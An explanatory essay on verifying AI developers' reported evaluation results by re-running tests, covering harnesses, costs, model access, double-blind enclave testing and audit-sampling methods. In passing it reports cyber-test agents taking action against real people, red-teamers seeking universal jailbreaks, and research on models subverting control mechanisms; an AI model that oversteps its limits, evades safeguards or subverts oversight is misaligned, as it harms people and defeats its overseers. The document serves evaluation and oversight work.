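# Re-running selected AI evaluations to verify developers' reported results

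## What it means to check a reported AI result by running the test again

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, ran the released o3 and got about 10%. Most published scores come from developers testing their own models, and they appear in launch announcements and in long technical documents called system cards. Buyers use these scores to compare products, and developers use some of them to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards before release. An outsider can check a score by running the test again, but this takes more care than it seems to, because a score depends on a lot besides the model.

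### What goes into a score

An evaluation is a defined test of an AI model, and its result is usually a score. The simplest kind works like a school exam. For example, GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. A program sends the questions to the model one at a time, finds the chosen letter in each reply and compares it with the answer key. A model that gets 150 right scores 75.8%.

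Agent tests are messier. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools. SWE-bench Verified illustrates the parts of such a test well, although developers have largely moved on from it. It has 500 tasks drawn from real bug reports in open-source software. The model gets the bug report and a copy of the code, then reads files, runs commands and edits the code to try to fix the bug. When it stops, automatic tests that it never saw run on the edited code, and the task counts as solved only if they pass.

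Everything that stands between the model and the score is the harness: the prompts, the tools, the control software and the scoring code. On the multiple-choice test the harness is thin, though it still settles whether the model may reason before it answers and what happens when a reply contains no clear letter. On the agent test it is thick. Someone has to decide which tools the model gets, how many steps it may take and how much text it may produce along the way. (The part of the harness that drives an agent also goes by the name "scaffold".)

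A checker also has to ask for a snapshot, meaning one fixed version of the model, because a product name may refer to one version in March and another in May.

A reported result is a score or finding that a developer publishes about its own model or gives to a regulator. Stated in full, it would be something like "this snapshot, in this harness, on these tasks, scored this much". In a re-run, an outside party (the checker) repeats the evaluation as closely as possible and compares the two scores. The reported result is a misstatement if it differs from what the stated procedure would give, whether because of a bug or a lie. If the checker changed the snapshot or the harness, the scores can differ without any misstatement.

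### Repeating a test, reviewing it, or building another

Running the test again is only one of the things an outsider can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts the options from the industry's point of view. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Forum in 2023, and its report describes what member firms do or have considered doing rather than setting a standard.

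To see how the options differ, suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 20% or more on a test of doing AI research without human help. The developer then reports that a model scored 18%.

A checker could repeat the developer's test on the same snapshot with the same prompts and scoring, which the Forum calls "replication testing". Assessors might repeat a whole set of evaluations when the risk is high and there is enough money. More commonly, the Forum reports, they repeat only the results that raise concerns because they are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. Its example, much like the 18% case, is a developer whose model falls just below the danger threshold for autonomous AI research. The Forum says replication often reveals coding errors in the original test, scores that swing with small changes in the prompt, or biased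 scoring methods, but it gives no cases or counts.

A checker could instead review the method without running the model, asking, for example, whether the tasks resemble AI research or programming puzzles. The Forum raises the same doubt about "capture the flag" contests, in which a model searches for a hidden string on a vulnerable computer. These contests may measure real attacking skill or only skill at puzzles. Reviewers can also check each step of the developer's reasoning from the score to the claim that the model is safe. The Forum concedes that this kind of review cannot find mistakes that appear only when the test is run.

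Instead of using the developer's test, the checker could examine the model with its own tasks and tools, or by trying to break the safeguards as an attacker would. The Forum classifies this as a check of "robustness", meaning whether the safety conclusion holds under a different method.

The three kinds of check catch different failures, so the invented 18% could pass one and fail another. The most important gap concerns elicitation, the effort a tester puts into getting a model's best performance. Suppose the developer gave the model poor tools and a short time limit, and said so in the system card. A faithful re-run would use the same tools and time limit and get roughly 18% again. The reported result would be accurate but might still badly understate what the model can do. Only a review of the method, or a fresh test by someone who tries harder, would reveal that.

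Re-running a test requires a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and the Forum admits that this is often difficult. It also takes computing time, and some of what the checker needs may be a trade secret or dangerous to share. Even when all of this is available, models give somewhat different answers from one run to the next.

### Which way a developer would want to be wrong

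A company that misreports its results will overstate the capabilities it sells, because a few more points on a coding or mathematics test make for a better launch. It may not overstate other capabilities.

The incentive is reversed for tests of dangerous capabilities, which measure how much a model could help someone do things like build a biological weapon or break into a network. Developers of the most advanced models have written safety frameworks that set thresholds for these capabilities. According to the Forum, a developer whose model crosses a threshold must add safeguards, test whether they work, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before continuing with training or release. This work takes time and money, and a developer can avoid it if the model scores just below the threshold.

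A company can bias its scores upward or downward without inventing any numbers. If a team tries thirty prompts on the coding test and keeps the best, but tries only one on the bioweapons test, it raises the first score and keeps the second low, both in the company's favour. On some tests, a company has reasons to want both a high score and a low one. Skill at finding holes in software, for example, is a selling point to security teams but also a reason for restrictions.

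How much a re-run can prove depends partly on whether its score is higher or lower than the developer's. When a checker gets a lower score on a coding test, the developer may have inflated its number, or the checker may have failed to get the model to perform as well. A higher score on a dangerous-capability test is harder to dismiss because, barring luck or leaked answers, the model did the tasks. A second low score on a dangerous-capability test is the least informative outcome, since it confirms that the developer followed its own procedure but leaves open whether the procedure was any good.

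### How much of the testing outsiders should do

The Forum in effect favors re-running only selected evaluations. This is reasonable given the costs, and it puts the effort where an error would do most harm. But in the Forum's account, developers engage the assessors at the times and depths they think most useful, which gives the company under examination considerable influence over what gets examined. The selection rule is also predictable, so a developer that knows only borderline scores are checked again has some reason to report a score that isn't borderline.

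*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader audit, in which auditors would have deep, secure access to a company's confidential information and examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. For evaluations, the paper argues that auditors should be able to define the measures and criteria themselves instead of validating those the company has picked. This argument has force because a company that chooses the test has already done much to determine the result, and confirming that result could make a poor test seem credible.

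Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the top level, they could rule out material deception, which in the accounting sense means deception large enough to change a reader's decision. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and think the two highest are not yet feasible. An ordinary re-run also seems to rank low on this scale, at least when the checker takes the company's word for which snapshot it has received.

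When auditors choose their own measures, their results don't show whether the company's reported result is correct. If a company reports 18% on its own test and an auditor finds 40% on a different one, the auditor has learned something important about the model, but nobody yet knows whether the 18% was true. Brundage and colleagues take this into account, since verifying the company's claims is half of what they ask auditors to do.

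Under the most sweeping proposal, third parties rather than developers would run every evaluation that a company reports at release. The company would provide a snapshot of the model at least a week before launch and name the evaluations it wants, and the third party would commit in advance to publishing the results on launch day. A company that believes its model needs a special harness could have the model tested with it, provided that a score from a standard harness was published alongside.

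The case for having a single tester rests more on developers' inconsistent methods than on dishonesty. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and gave it a planning tool; for Claude 4 it ran all 500 and dropped the tool. OpenAI used a subset of 477 for a long time. Readers compared these scores as if they measured the same thing. Re-running each test exactly as the developer ran it would confirm all the scores but leave them just as hard to compare, whereas a single tester using one method would make them comparable.

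The proposal would be expensive and would need testing organisations to have far more capacity than they do now. A week is also a long time just before a launch. The proposal would remove the need to check a developer's arithmetic, but companies would still pick which evaluations to submit, and somebody would still have to confirm that the snapshot tested was the one released. It also would not help check the thousands of scores that developers have already published under their own methods. A selective re-run remains the only direct test of those scores.

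### Outside checking in late 2026

Much of the current activity goes back to September 29, 2026, when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control, one of which is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether a company's safety controls are working. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire one by December 31, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may audit or what independence requires; Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and has an interest in the answer. Two of the companies have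 also let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the firm. Anthropic has started to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge but thinks it plausibly satisfies the accord.

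None of the accord's four layers, as Mascellino lists them, requires an auditor to repeat a reported result. The embedded work announced so far mostly involves other kinds of check. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which is a review of method. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months on their own question, set out in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), of whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align or control them. The evaluators' own open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories and sets five conditions, including independence, transparency and protection from retaliation, but none of them requires re-runs. A private agreement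 could still require them, since companies usually grant this kind of access through one-off contracts whose terms, Brundage and colleagues note, the public rarely sees. The signatories do ask for the same systems, data and tools that a company's own senior risk assessors use. An evaluator with that much access could probably re-run most of what the company reports, if it chose to spend its time that way.

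## Which evaluations an outsider can re-run

Even an evaluator with an insider's access could not repeat every evaluation in a system card. An evaluator can redo a multiple-choice test in an afternoon, but a laboratory study of novices following a model's advice may take months, and a later study cannot use the same people as novices.

### From question sets to laboratories

Evaluations that use public question sets are the easiest to re-run. The checker needs the questions, the settings and access to the model's API, the interface programs use to send it prompts. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) supplies much of this information for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, including the exact model name to request and the use of default sampling settings, high thinking and mostly one attempt per question. The cost is small. If a model writes 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer and the developer charges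 $25 per million tokens, running the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond costs about $50.

Safeguards can distort the results of even this test. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, automatic filters screened every prompt for topics such as biology and cybersecurity, and API users got a refusal whenever a filter flagged a prompt. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that when the testing company Vals AI ran GPQA Diamond, the score was 93.18% if an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the refused questions, and 55.56% if refusals counted as failures. A checker unaware of the filters could have taken the lower score as evidence of a huge misstatement by Anthropic.

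When the answers are essays, a second model often grades them, and the checker needs the same version of that grader with the same instructions. If the developer used an internal grader, or one it has since retired, the checker has to substitute another. A stricter grader will lower the score even if the tested model's replies haven't changed.

Agent tasks cost far more because the checker pays for every step. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the model must work out by playing. Running Claude Opus 4.8 on 55 games cost more than $10,000, and the model scored 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation changed its standard prompt at about the same time and decided not to re-test six earlier models because re-testing them would have cost an estimated $40,000. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's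 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* put the cost of that model's run at $26,000, although the foundation's policy caps a run at $10,000.

Sometimes the obstacle to re-running an evaluation is access to the developer's harness rather than money. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google (2026) used the default harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at the command line, and outsiders can do the same. On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, Google averaged five runs in an internal version of its Antigravity harness. Outsiders can also average five runs, but they can't use the internal harness.

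The test environment may also have changed for good reasons. The UK government's AI Security Institute used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests, to match what an attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents took action against real people. The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring the institute added before resuming most of its work. A checker would have to remove those protections to repeat one of the earlier runs exactly.

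In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get around a model's safeguards. An outsider can easily check a successful attack by repeating it, but a failure to find one is much harder to check. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that government bodies, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. Repeating just 2,000 hours of this work would cost $300,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. If a second team also found nothing, it might just be less skilled. If it found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic's statement could still have been true when the company made it.

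Studies of whether people do better with a model's help usually split participants at random into a group that has the model and a group that doesn't. If 100 people work two eight-hour days at $40 an hour, their pay alone comes to $64,000. A repeat needs new participants, because the first ones have now had practice. With 50 people in each group and about half of them succeeding, chance could easily shift the measured difference by 20 percentage points in either direction. The comparison group also changes over time, because people without the tested model can now find better free models online than earlier participants could.

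Laboratory studies have all these problems and also need benches, materials, safety approval and weeks of supervision. Researchers use harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms, but a second laboratory will still have different equipment and instructors. Some programmes combine several kinds of test. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which the US standards agency NIST put seven applications through model testing, red-teaming and field testing. A checker could probably repeat the model testing with software alone, but the rest would need people.

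The costs below are order-of-magnitude estimates for a single re-run. The estimates for red-teaming and for studies with people are based on assumed hours and pay.

| Kind of evaluation | What the checker needs | Rough cost | What blocks an exact repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public question set | Questions, settings, API access | Tens to hundreds of dollars | Refusals by safeguards; retired snapshots |
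| Test graded by another model | The same, plus the grading model and its instructions | Perhaps double | An internal or retired grader |
| Agent tasks in software | Tasks, tools, a sealed-off computer, the developer's harness | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars | An internal harness; changes to the environment or to live websites |
| Private or hazardous question set | The owner's permission and a secure place to run the test | Computing as above, plus legal and security work | Secrecy on either side |
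| Expert red-teaming | Specialists, long access, the safeguards as they stood | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Different testers; updated safeguards |
| Study of people using the model | Participants, a comparison group, graders who don't know who had the model | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars | New participants; better free tools for the comparison group |
| Laboratory study | The same, plus a laboratory, materials, supervisors and safety approval | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more | All of the above, plus differences between laboratories |

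### When the checker cannot get the model

A checker can't re-run even an inexpensive test without access to the model that the developer tested. Developers often test a checkpoint, which is a copy saved partway through training, and release a later one. They also build models that they never release to the public. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 in June, outsiders could not independently test Mythos 5. The developer still has the files in these cases, so the remedy is fairly simple. It can archive every snapshot behind a reported result and let the checker use it.

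Evaluations of models without safeguards are harder to re-run. A developer may remove the filters before a dangerous-capability test so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. An outsider who repeats the test on the public product will mostly measure the filters. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tested Fable 5 before its launch, says Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, which provides very little evidence of what the underlying model can do. Only the developer can provide the unfiltered version, and it has good reason to be careful about who gets it.

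Outsiders also cannot re-run an evaluation if they lose access to the model. On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and the company switched both models off for every customer. Schenck (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* that Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. For those 19 days, no customer could have re-run any of the published evaluations. Ordinary retirements are permanent, but if a model has open weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone who has downloaded them can keep running it.

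### Secrets on both sides

A good set of questions about biological weapons is partly a guide to what matters in making them, so a developer has reason to keep it private. The owners of independent tests worry instead that questions that reach a developer's servers may end up in training data, by accident or otherwise, and that later models will then score well from memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models.

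ARC Prize tests leading models on a "semi-private" set of puzzles, which it sends through developers' APIs. To limit the risk of leakage, it requires every developer to agree to zero data retention, meaning that the developer stores neither the prompts nor the answers. ARC Prize admits that some leakage is still possible, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

In June 2026 ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data retention terms. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for models of this class for at least 30 days to catch misuse, then deletes them automatically unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. ARC Prize said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Its decision seems right to me as self-protection, or at least consistent, because ARC Prize would have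 found it hard to refuse other developers after making an exception for one.

Anthropic loosened its data retention terms over the summer. In August, a day after OpenAI described similar technology, The Stack reported that Anthropic was preparing a system that would keep retained data on customers' own infrastructure. In September, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Anthropic dropped the requirement after businesses objected. It now tells some organisations that they may use Fable with zero retention. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score on ARC-AGI-3. The entry shows the June launch date but not the date or terms of the test, so it is unclear whether the new retention rules made the test possible.

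### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 27, 2026) announced a technical way around the conflict. Google DeepMind let two outside bodies test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with secret prompts. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

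The tests ran in a secure enclave, a computing environment whose memory the chip itself encrypts, so that even the owner of the machine should be unable to read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software inside, and outsiders can compare this with the fingerprint of the software they agreed to. Trask and colleagues set out the general procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and scoring code.
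2. One of them starts the enclave on a cloud service. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other privilege.
3. Both ask for the signed fingerprint and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the test to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real material. Either may black out secret parts of its code, provided that those parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
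6. Each reads what the other has left visible and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party they chose beforehand.

OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the PySyft software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators never saw Gemini's weights and Google saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses. AVERI decrypted the responses to the MLCommons prompts, and its staff graded them. No model had processed those prompts before, so Gemini could not have learned them in training.

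The pilot shows that two organisations can run a secret test on a secret model without revealing either to the other, as long as they place some trust in Google. The design protects users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In the pilot, however, the cloud provider was Google, the company that wasn't supposed to see the prompts. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's services both signed and verified the fingerprint. AVERI also knowingly accepted that some of Google's proprietary code could not be inspected. Running the test on another company's cloud would separate the parties better.

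The pilot did not check a reported result either. Trask and colleagues give no scores and make no comparison with Google's. The model was small enough to fit on one chip, whereas the largest models need many. It was also more than a year old, going by Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025). Still, the pilot was a large advance on a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK institute used the tiny public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, and most of the effort goes into legal agreements and code review.

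The same technique could help a checker re-run a developer's own hazardous tests. The developer would supply the model and the questions, and the checker would approve the scoring code and receive only the score. The checker could then confirm the reported score without reading the dangerous questions, but would still need proof of which model had answered.

### Partial checks

When a full repeat is impossible, a checker can re-score saved transcripts, the records of what the model was asked and what it replied. This costs little and needs no access to the model. In human studies, new graders can also re-mark the participants' work without knowing who had the model's help. Re-scoring catches grading mistakes, bad arithmetic and missing items, but it doesn't reveal whether a developer ran the test five times and handed over the best set, or gave the model poor tools.

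Transcripts can also be misleading about which model wrote an answer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 4.8 answered instead whenever a filter flagged a prompt to Fable 5, and the software recorded the switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer. A checker who received only the answers would have attributed those from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. The checker should therefore ask for complete logs from every run, including abandoned ones.

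Repeating only a subset of items reduces the cost roughly in proportion. Running Opus 4.8 on 55 games cost $10,000, so ten games would cost about $1,800. The smaller sample also makes the score less precise. If a model truly solves 70% of 500 tasks, its score on a random 50 could easily be 12 points too high or too low, so the checker would notice a large exaggeration but probably miss a five-point one. Comparing results task by task helps somewhat. The checker also has to pick the items, and do so after the developer has handed over its results for all of them, because a developer that knew the sample in advance could take care over those items alone.

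Finally, the checker can watch the developer run the test, in person or through live access to the logs. This suits tests whose harness the developer can't share, and it may be the only realistic option for a laboratory study, where the checker can confirm that the researchers assigned people to groups at random and gave both groups the same time. The checker would also notice an undisclosed tool or a discarded run. But the checker sees only this run, and the published score may have come from an earlier one under looser conditions. The checker would also miss any weeks the developer had spent adjusting prompts to suit the test, unless the developer had kept records of them. For a study with human participants, the checker has to be there from the start, so the developer must invite them before anyone knows whether the result will be worth checking.

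## Choosing which results to re-run: audit sampling and materiality

Re-scoring transcripts and repeating subsets of tasks make each check cheaper, but a checker still can't afford to check everything. Suppose a developer reports 60 results for a new model, from mathematics scores to tests of bioweapons knowledge, and the checker has money for 20 re-runs. How the checker picks those 20 limits what anyone can conclude about the other 40.

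Financial auditors also have to choose which invoices and payments to check, and they have written rules for doing so. They call a re-run "reperformance", which the PCAOB's *AS 1105* defines as independently carrying out procedures that company staff originally performed. The PCAOB oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, while many other countries adopt the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) with small changes. Under either set of rules, auditors identify the full set of items, decide how large an error would matter, judge where errors are likely, choose what to test, and work out what any errors imply for the rest. Most of this applies to AI results too, though the arithmetic in the last step doesn't transfer neatly.

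### Listing everything the developer ran

Auditors call the full set of items the population. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard, requires auditors to obtain evidence that the population is complete before they draw a sample from it. For an AI model, the obvious population is every score in the system card and the launch announcement. The checker still has to decide what counts as one result. A table with ten tests, each run with and without tools, could be ten results or twenty. Counting twenty is safer because a developer can report one column correctly and the other incorrectly.

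A list of published results can't reveal results that the developer left out. Similarly, the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, warns auditors that sampling recorded items can't reveal omitted ones. An auditor can instead sample other records where a missing item would have left a trace, such as later cash payments to find purchases that a company never booked, or shipping documents to find unrecorded sales.

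A checker can also look for evaluations that the developer left out of the system card. Computing clusters log jobs, contractors who recruit participants send invoices, and a company's safety framework may name tests it has promised to run. A checker with access to the job logs could list every completed evaluation of the released snapshot and compare the list with the system card. Suppose the logs show 75 evaluations and the card reports 60. Most of the missing 15 may be duplicates or abandoned prototypes, but if two are cyber tests on which the model crossed a danger threshold, omitting them is worse than most errors the checker could find in the 60. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. A checker who has only API access can't rule out such omissions and should say that the conclusions cover only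 published results.

A checker may select a result and then find that it can't be re-run. Under IAASA's standard, if an auditor can't test a selected item, for instance because the company has lost the paperwork, and has no suitable alternative, the auditor must treat the item as misstated. The PCAOB is more lenient about account balances. Untested items matter only if counting them as misstated would change the conclusion, although the auditor should also consider whether the reason they couldn't be tested reflects on management's integrity.

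AI checkers need some rule like this because developers control much of what makes a test repeatable. If the checker drew a substitute whenever a developer had deleted a snapshot or refused to share a harness, the developer could protect any result by making it impossible to repeat. In a workable version, the checker would remove results that nobody could repeat, such as laboratory studies, before the draw and say so in the report. After the draw, any result that the developer can't support would be counted as misstated, without accusing anyone of lying.

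### How large an error has to be to matter

Financial auditors look for material misstatements rather than every wrong number. IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 320 Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010) describes misstatements as material if they could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. Omissions can be material, and so can small errors that add up. An auditor might start with a threshold of 5% of a manufacturer's pre-tax profit. If the company earned $100 million before tax, a $6 million error would then be material, while a $1 million error usually wouldn't be.

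No fixed percentage works as a materiality threshold for AI scores, because whether an error matters depends on how close the score is to the cutoff for the decision it supports. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model scores at least 50% on a dangerous-capability test. If the developer reports 48% and the true score is 51%, the 3-point error lets it skip the safeguards. If it reports 10% and the true score is 13%, the error doesn't change the decision. The direction of the error also matters. If the developer reports 48% and the true score is 45%, the safeguards aren't required in either case.

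Scores that developers advertise to buyers have no threshold, but buyers compare models, so the checker can use the nearest competitor's score as one. If a model reports 81% on a coding test, a 3-point exaggeration matters when its rival has 79%, but much less when the rival has 60%. Some safety thresholds are written in words, such as "meaningful help to a novice". In those cases, the checker can ask the developer before any re-run what score would have changed its decision, and record the answer.

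The IAASB warns that individually harmless errors can add up to a material one, so auditors plan their tests around a smaller figure, called performance materiality. Errors in AI scores can add up too. A safety team may judge biological risk from six tests read together, and if each score is 2 points too low, the team may wrongly conclude that the model is safe, even though no single error would have changed the decision. A checker could allow for this by treating an error as material if it is at least, for example, three-quarters of the distance between the reported score and the threshold. With a reported score of 48% and a threshold of 50%, an error of 1.5 points would be material.

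A misreported result can matter whatever the size of the error. An invented score is alarming wherever it appears, and the PCAOB notes that discovering fraud ordinarily calls for wider consideration than discovering an error. Some results are reported in words, not numbers. The later British edition of the materiality standard, FRC's *ISA (UK) 320* (2022), has auditors consider whether such statements could be materially misstated. If a developer writes that no tester broke through its safeguards, and one tester did, the error can't be measured in percentage points, but readers would still want to know about it.

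The distance rule also has a serious weakness, because the checker calculates the distance using the score that is in doubt. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from critical thresholds, which is sensible if the reported scores are accurate. But if the threshold is 50% and a developer reports 10% when the true score is 55%, the model appears to be 40 points below the threshold, and a checker who re-runs only tests with scores near the threshold will never re-run that one. An honest slip is unlikely to produce a 45-point error, but a broken scoring script or a lie easily could.

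### Signs that a result may be wrong

Auditors consider how likely an error is as well as how much it would matter. The PCAOB allows them to select items that are "suspicious, unusual, or particularly risk-prone", or that have a history of error. Some of the signs that an AI result is more likely to be wrong already appear in the Forum's advice on what to replicate.

- Nearness to a threshold. A score just on the convenient side of a line deserves attention because an error there would matter and because the developer had a motive to keep adjusting the test until the score landed there.
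- Surprise. The score is out of line with the previous model, with outsiders' tests or with the model's other scores. One example would be a model that gains 15 points on every coding test and nothing on finding software vulnerabilities.
- Discretion in scoring. Auditors expect more misstatement where people set values subjectively, according to IAASA's standard. A multiple-choice test leaves little room for this. A test in which the developer's own staff judge whether an answer would really have helped a bomb-maker leaves a lot.
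- Release pressure. The test finished two days before an announced launch, or a bad score would have delayed it.
- Earlier errors. The developer has had to correct this score before, or the test shares a harness with one that had a bug.

A surprising score is probably the weakest of these signals by itself, because AI models often make sudden progress and the score may be accurate. Discretion in scoring seems to me more useful, since a checker can assess it from the test's documentation without knowing anything about the model.

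Choosing results by signals is efficient, but the findings apply only to the results the checker chose. *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2022), IAASA's companion standard on audit evidence, states that testing hand-picked items provides no audit evidence about the remainder. If a checker re-runs the ten most suspicious results and finds four misstatements, it doesn't follow that 40% of all 60 are wrong. If all ten hold up, readers will feel somewhat more confident in the other 50, perhaps rightly, but nobody can quantify how much more confident they should be.

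### What a random draw can catch

To draw conclusions about results that nobody re-ran, the checker has to choose which results to re-run at random. The most suitable method is discovery sampling, which aims to find at least one bad item if there are more than a few. In *Statistical Sampling*, a guide from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), the auditor determines the sample size by specifying an intolerable error rate and the desired chance of finding at least one error if the true rate is that high.

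The formula is short. If a list has N results, k of them misstated, and the checker draws n at random, then

chance of drawing at least one misstated result = 1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. The top of the fraction counts the draws that contain only sound results, and the bottom counts all draws, so the fraction is the chance of missing every misstatement. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, a page by the US national laboratory PNNL, applies the formula to searching a building for contamination and notes that it works for any finite set of items. The formula assumes that testing a bad item always reveals the problem, which is optimistic for AI re-runs.

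Suppose three of 60 results are misstated and an auditor draws ten at random to re-run. The chance that all three misstatements are among the 50 results not drawn is 50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58, or about 57%, so the chance of drawing at least one is about 43%. The table gives the chances for other numbers.

| Results re-run, out of 60 | If 1 is misstated | If 3 are misstated | If 6 are misstated |
|---|---|---|---|
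| 10 | 17% | 43% | 68% |
| 20 | 33% | 71% | 92% |
| 30 | 50% | 88% | 99% |
| 38 | 63% | 95% | Over 99% |

If three of 60 reported results are misstated, the checker needs to re-run 38 to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them. At an average of $5,000 per re-run, that would cost $190,000, compared with $300,000 for re-running all 60. If only one result is misstated, the checker needs 57 re-runs for the same chance of drawing it.

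Sampling saves financial auditors far more work because their populations are so much larger. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor who will tolerate a 5% failure rate in an internal control tests 60 items, finds no failures and may reasonably conclude that the true rate is acceptable. Sixty items is a tiny fraction of a company's 100,000 invoices, but it is the whole list for a developer with 60 results. The sample needed grows much more slowly than the population. If 5% of items are bad, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them must test 38 items out of 60, 56 out of 600 or about 59 out of any very large number. The saving therefore comes almost entirely from having a long list, and IAASA's standard acknowledges that sampling is often inefficient for small populations.

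One way for a checker to limit costs is to re-run all the cheap tests and sample only the expensive ones. The PCAOB mentions testing every item where the procedure can be automated, and public question sets are close to that. If 25 of the 60 results come from question sets that cost about $100 each to run, the checker can re-run all 25 for about $2,500. The danger is that the checker stops there, because confirming the cheap results doesn't show that the agent or red-teaming results are accurate.

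Grouping the results by harness also helps, because mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose the 60 results come from six harnesses, ten from each, and a scoring bug in one harness affects all ten of its results. Ten random re-runs have an 86% chance of including at least one bad result. Re-running one random result from each harness, which auditors call stratification, takes only six re-runs and is certain to include one. This works well for catching careless mistakes, but it wouldn't do much to catch a developer that had falsified a single score.

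Other evidence can justify a smaller sample too. The PCAOB's standard includes a simple model that multiplies risks. Suppose the auditor wants at most a 5% chance of missing a material error and assumes that one will occur. The auditor also estimates that the company's own controls would miss half of such errors, and that other audit work would miss 30% of those the controls missed. The acceptable chance of missing the error in the sample is then 0.05 / (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33%. With 60 AI results, three of them misstated, accepting a 33% chance of missing all three, rather than 5%, would cut the sample from 38 to 19.

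For AI, the company's controls might be a separate internal team that re-runs scores before publication, and the other audit work might be a review of transcripts. Nobody has measured how many errors such a team catches, so the 50% would be a guess. A checker who accepted the developer's own estimate would let the developer shrink the sample. The PCAOB presents the model as a planning aid, not a complete formula.

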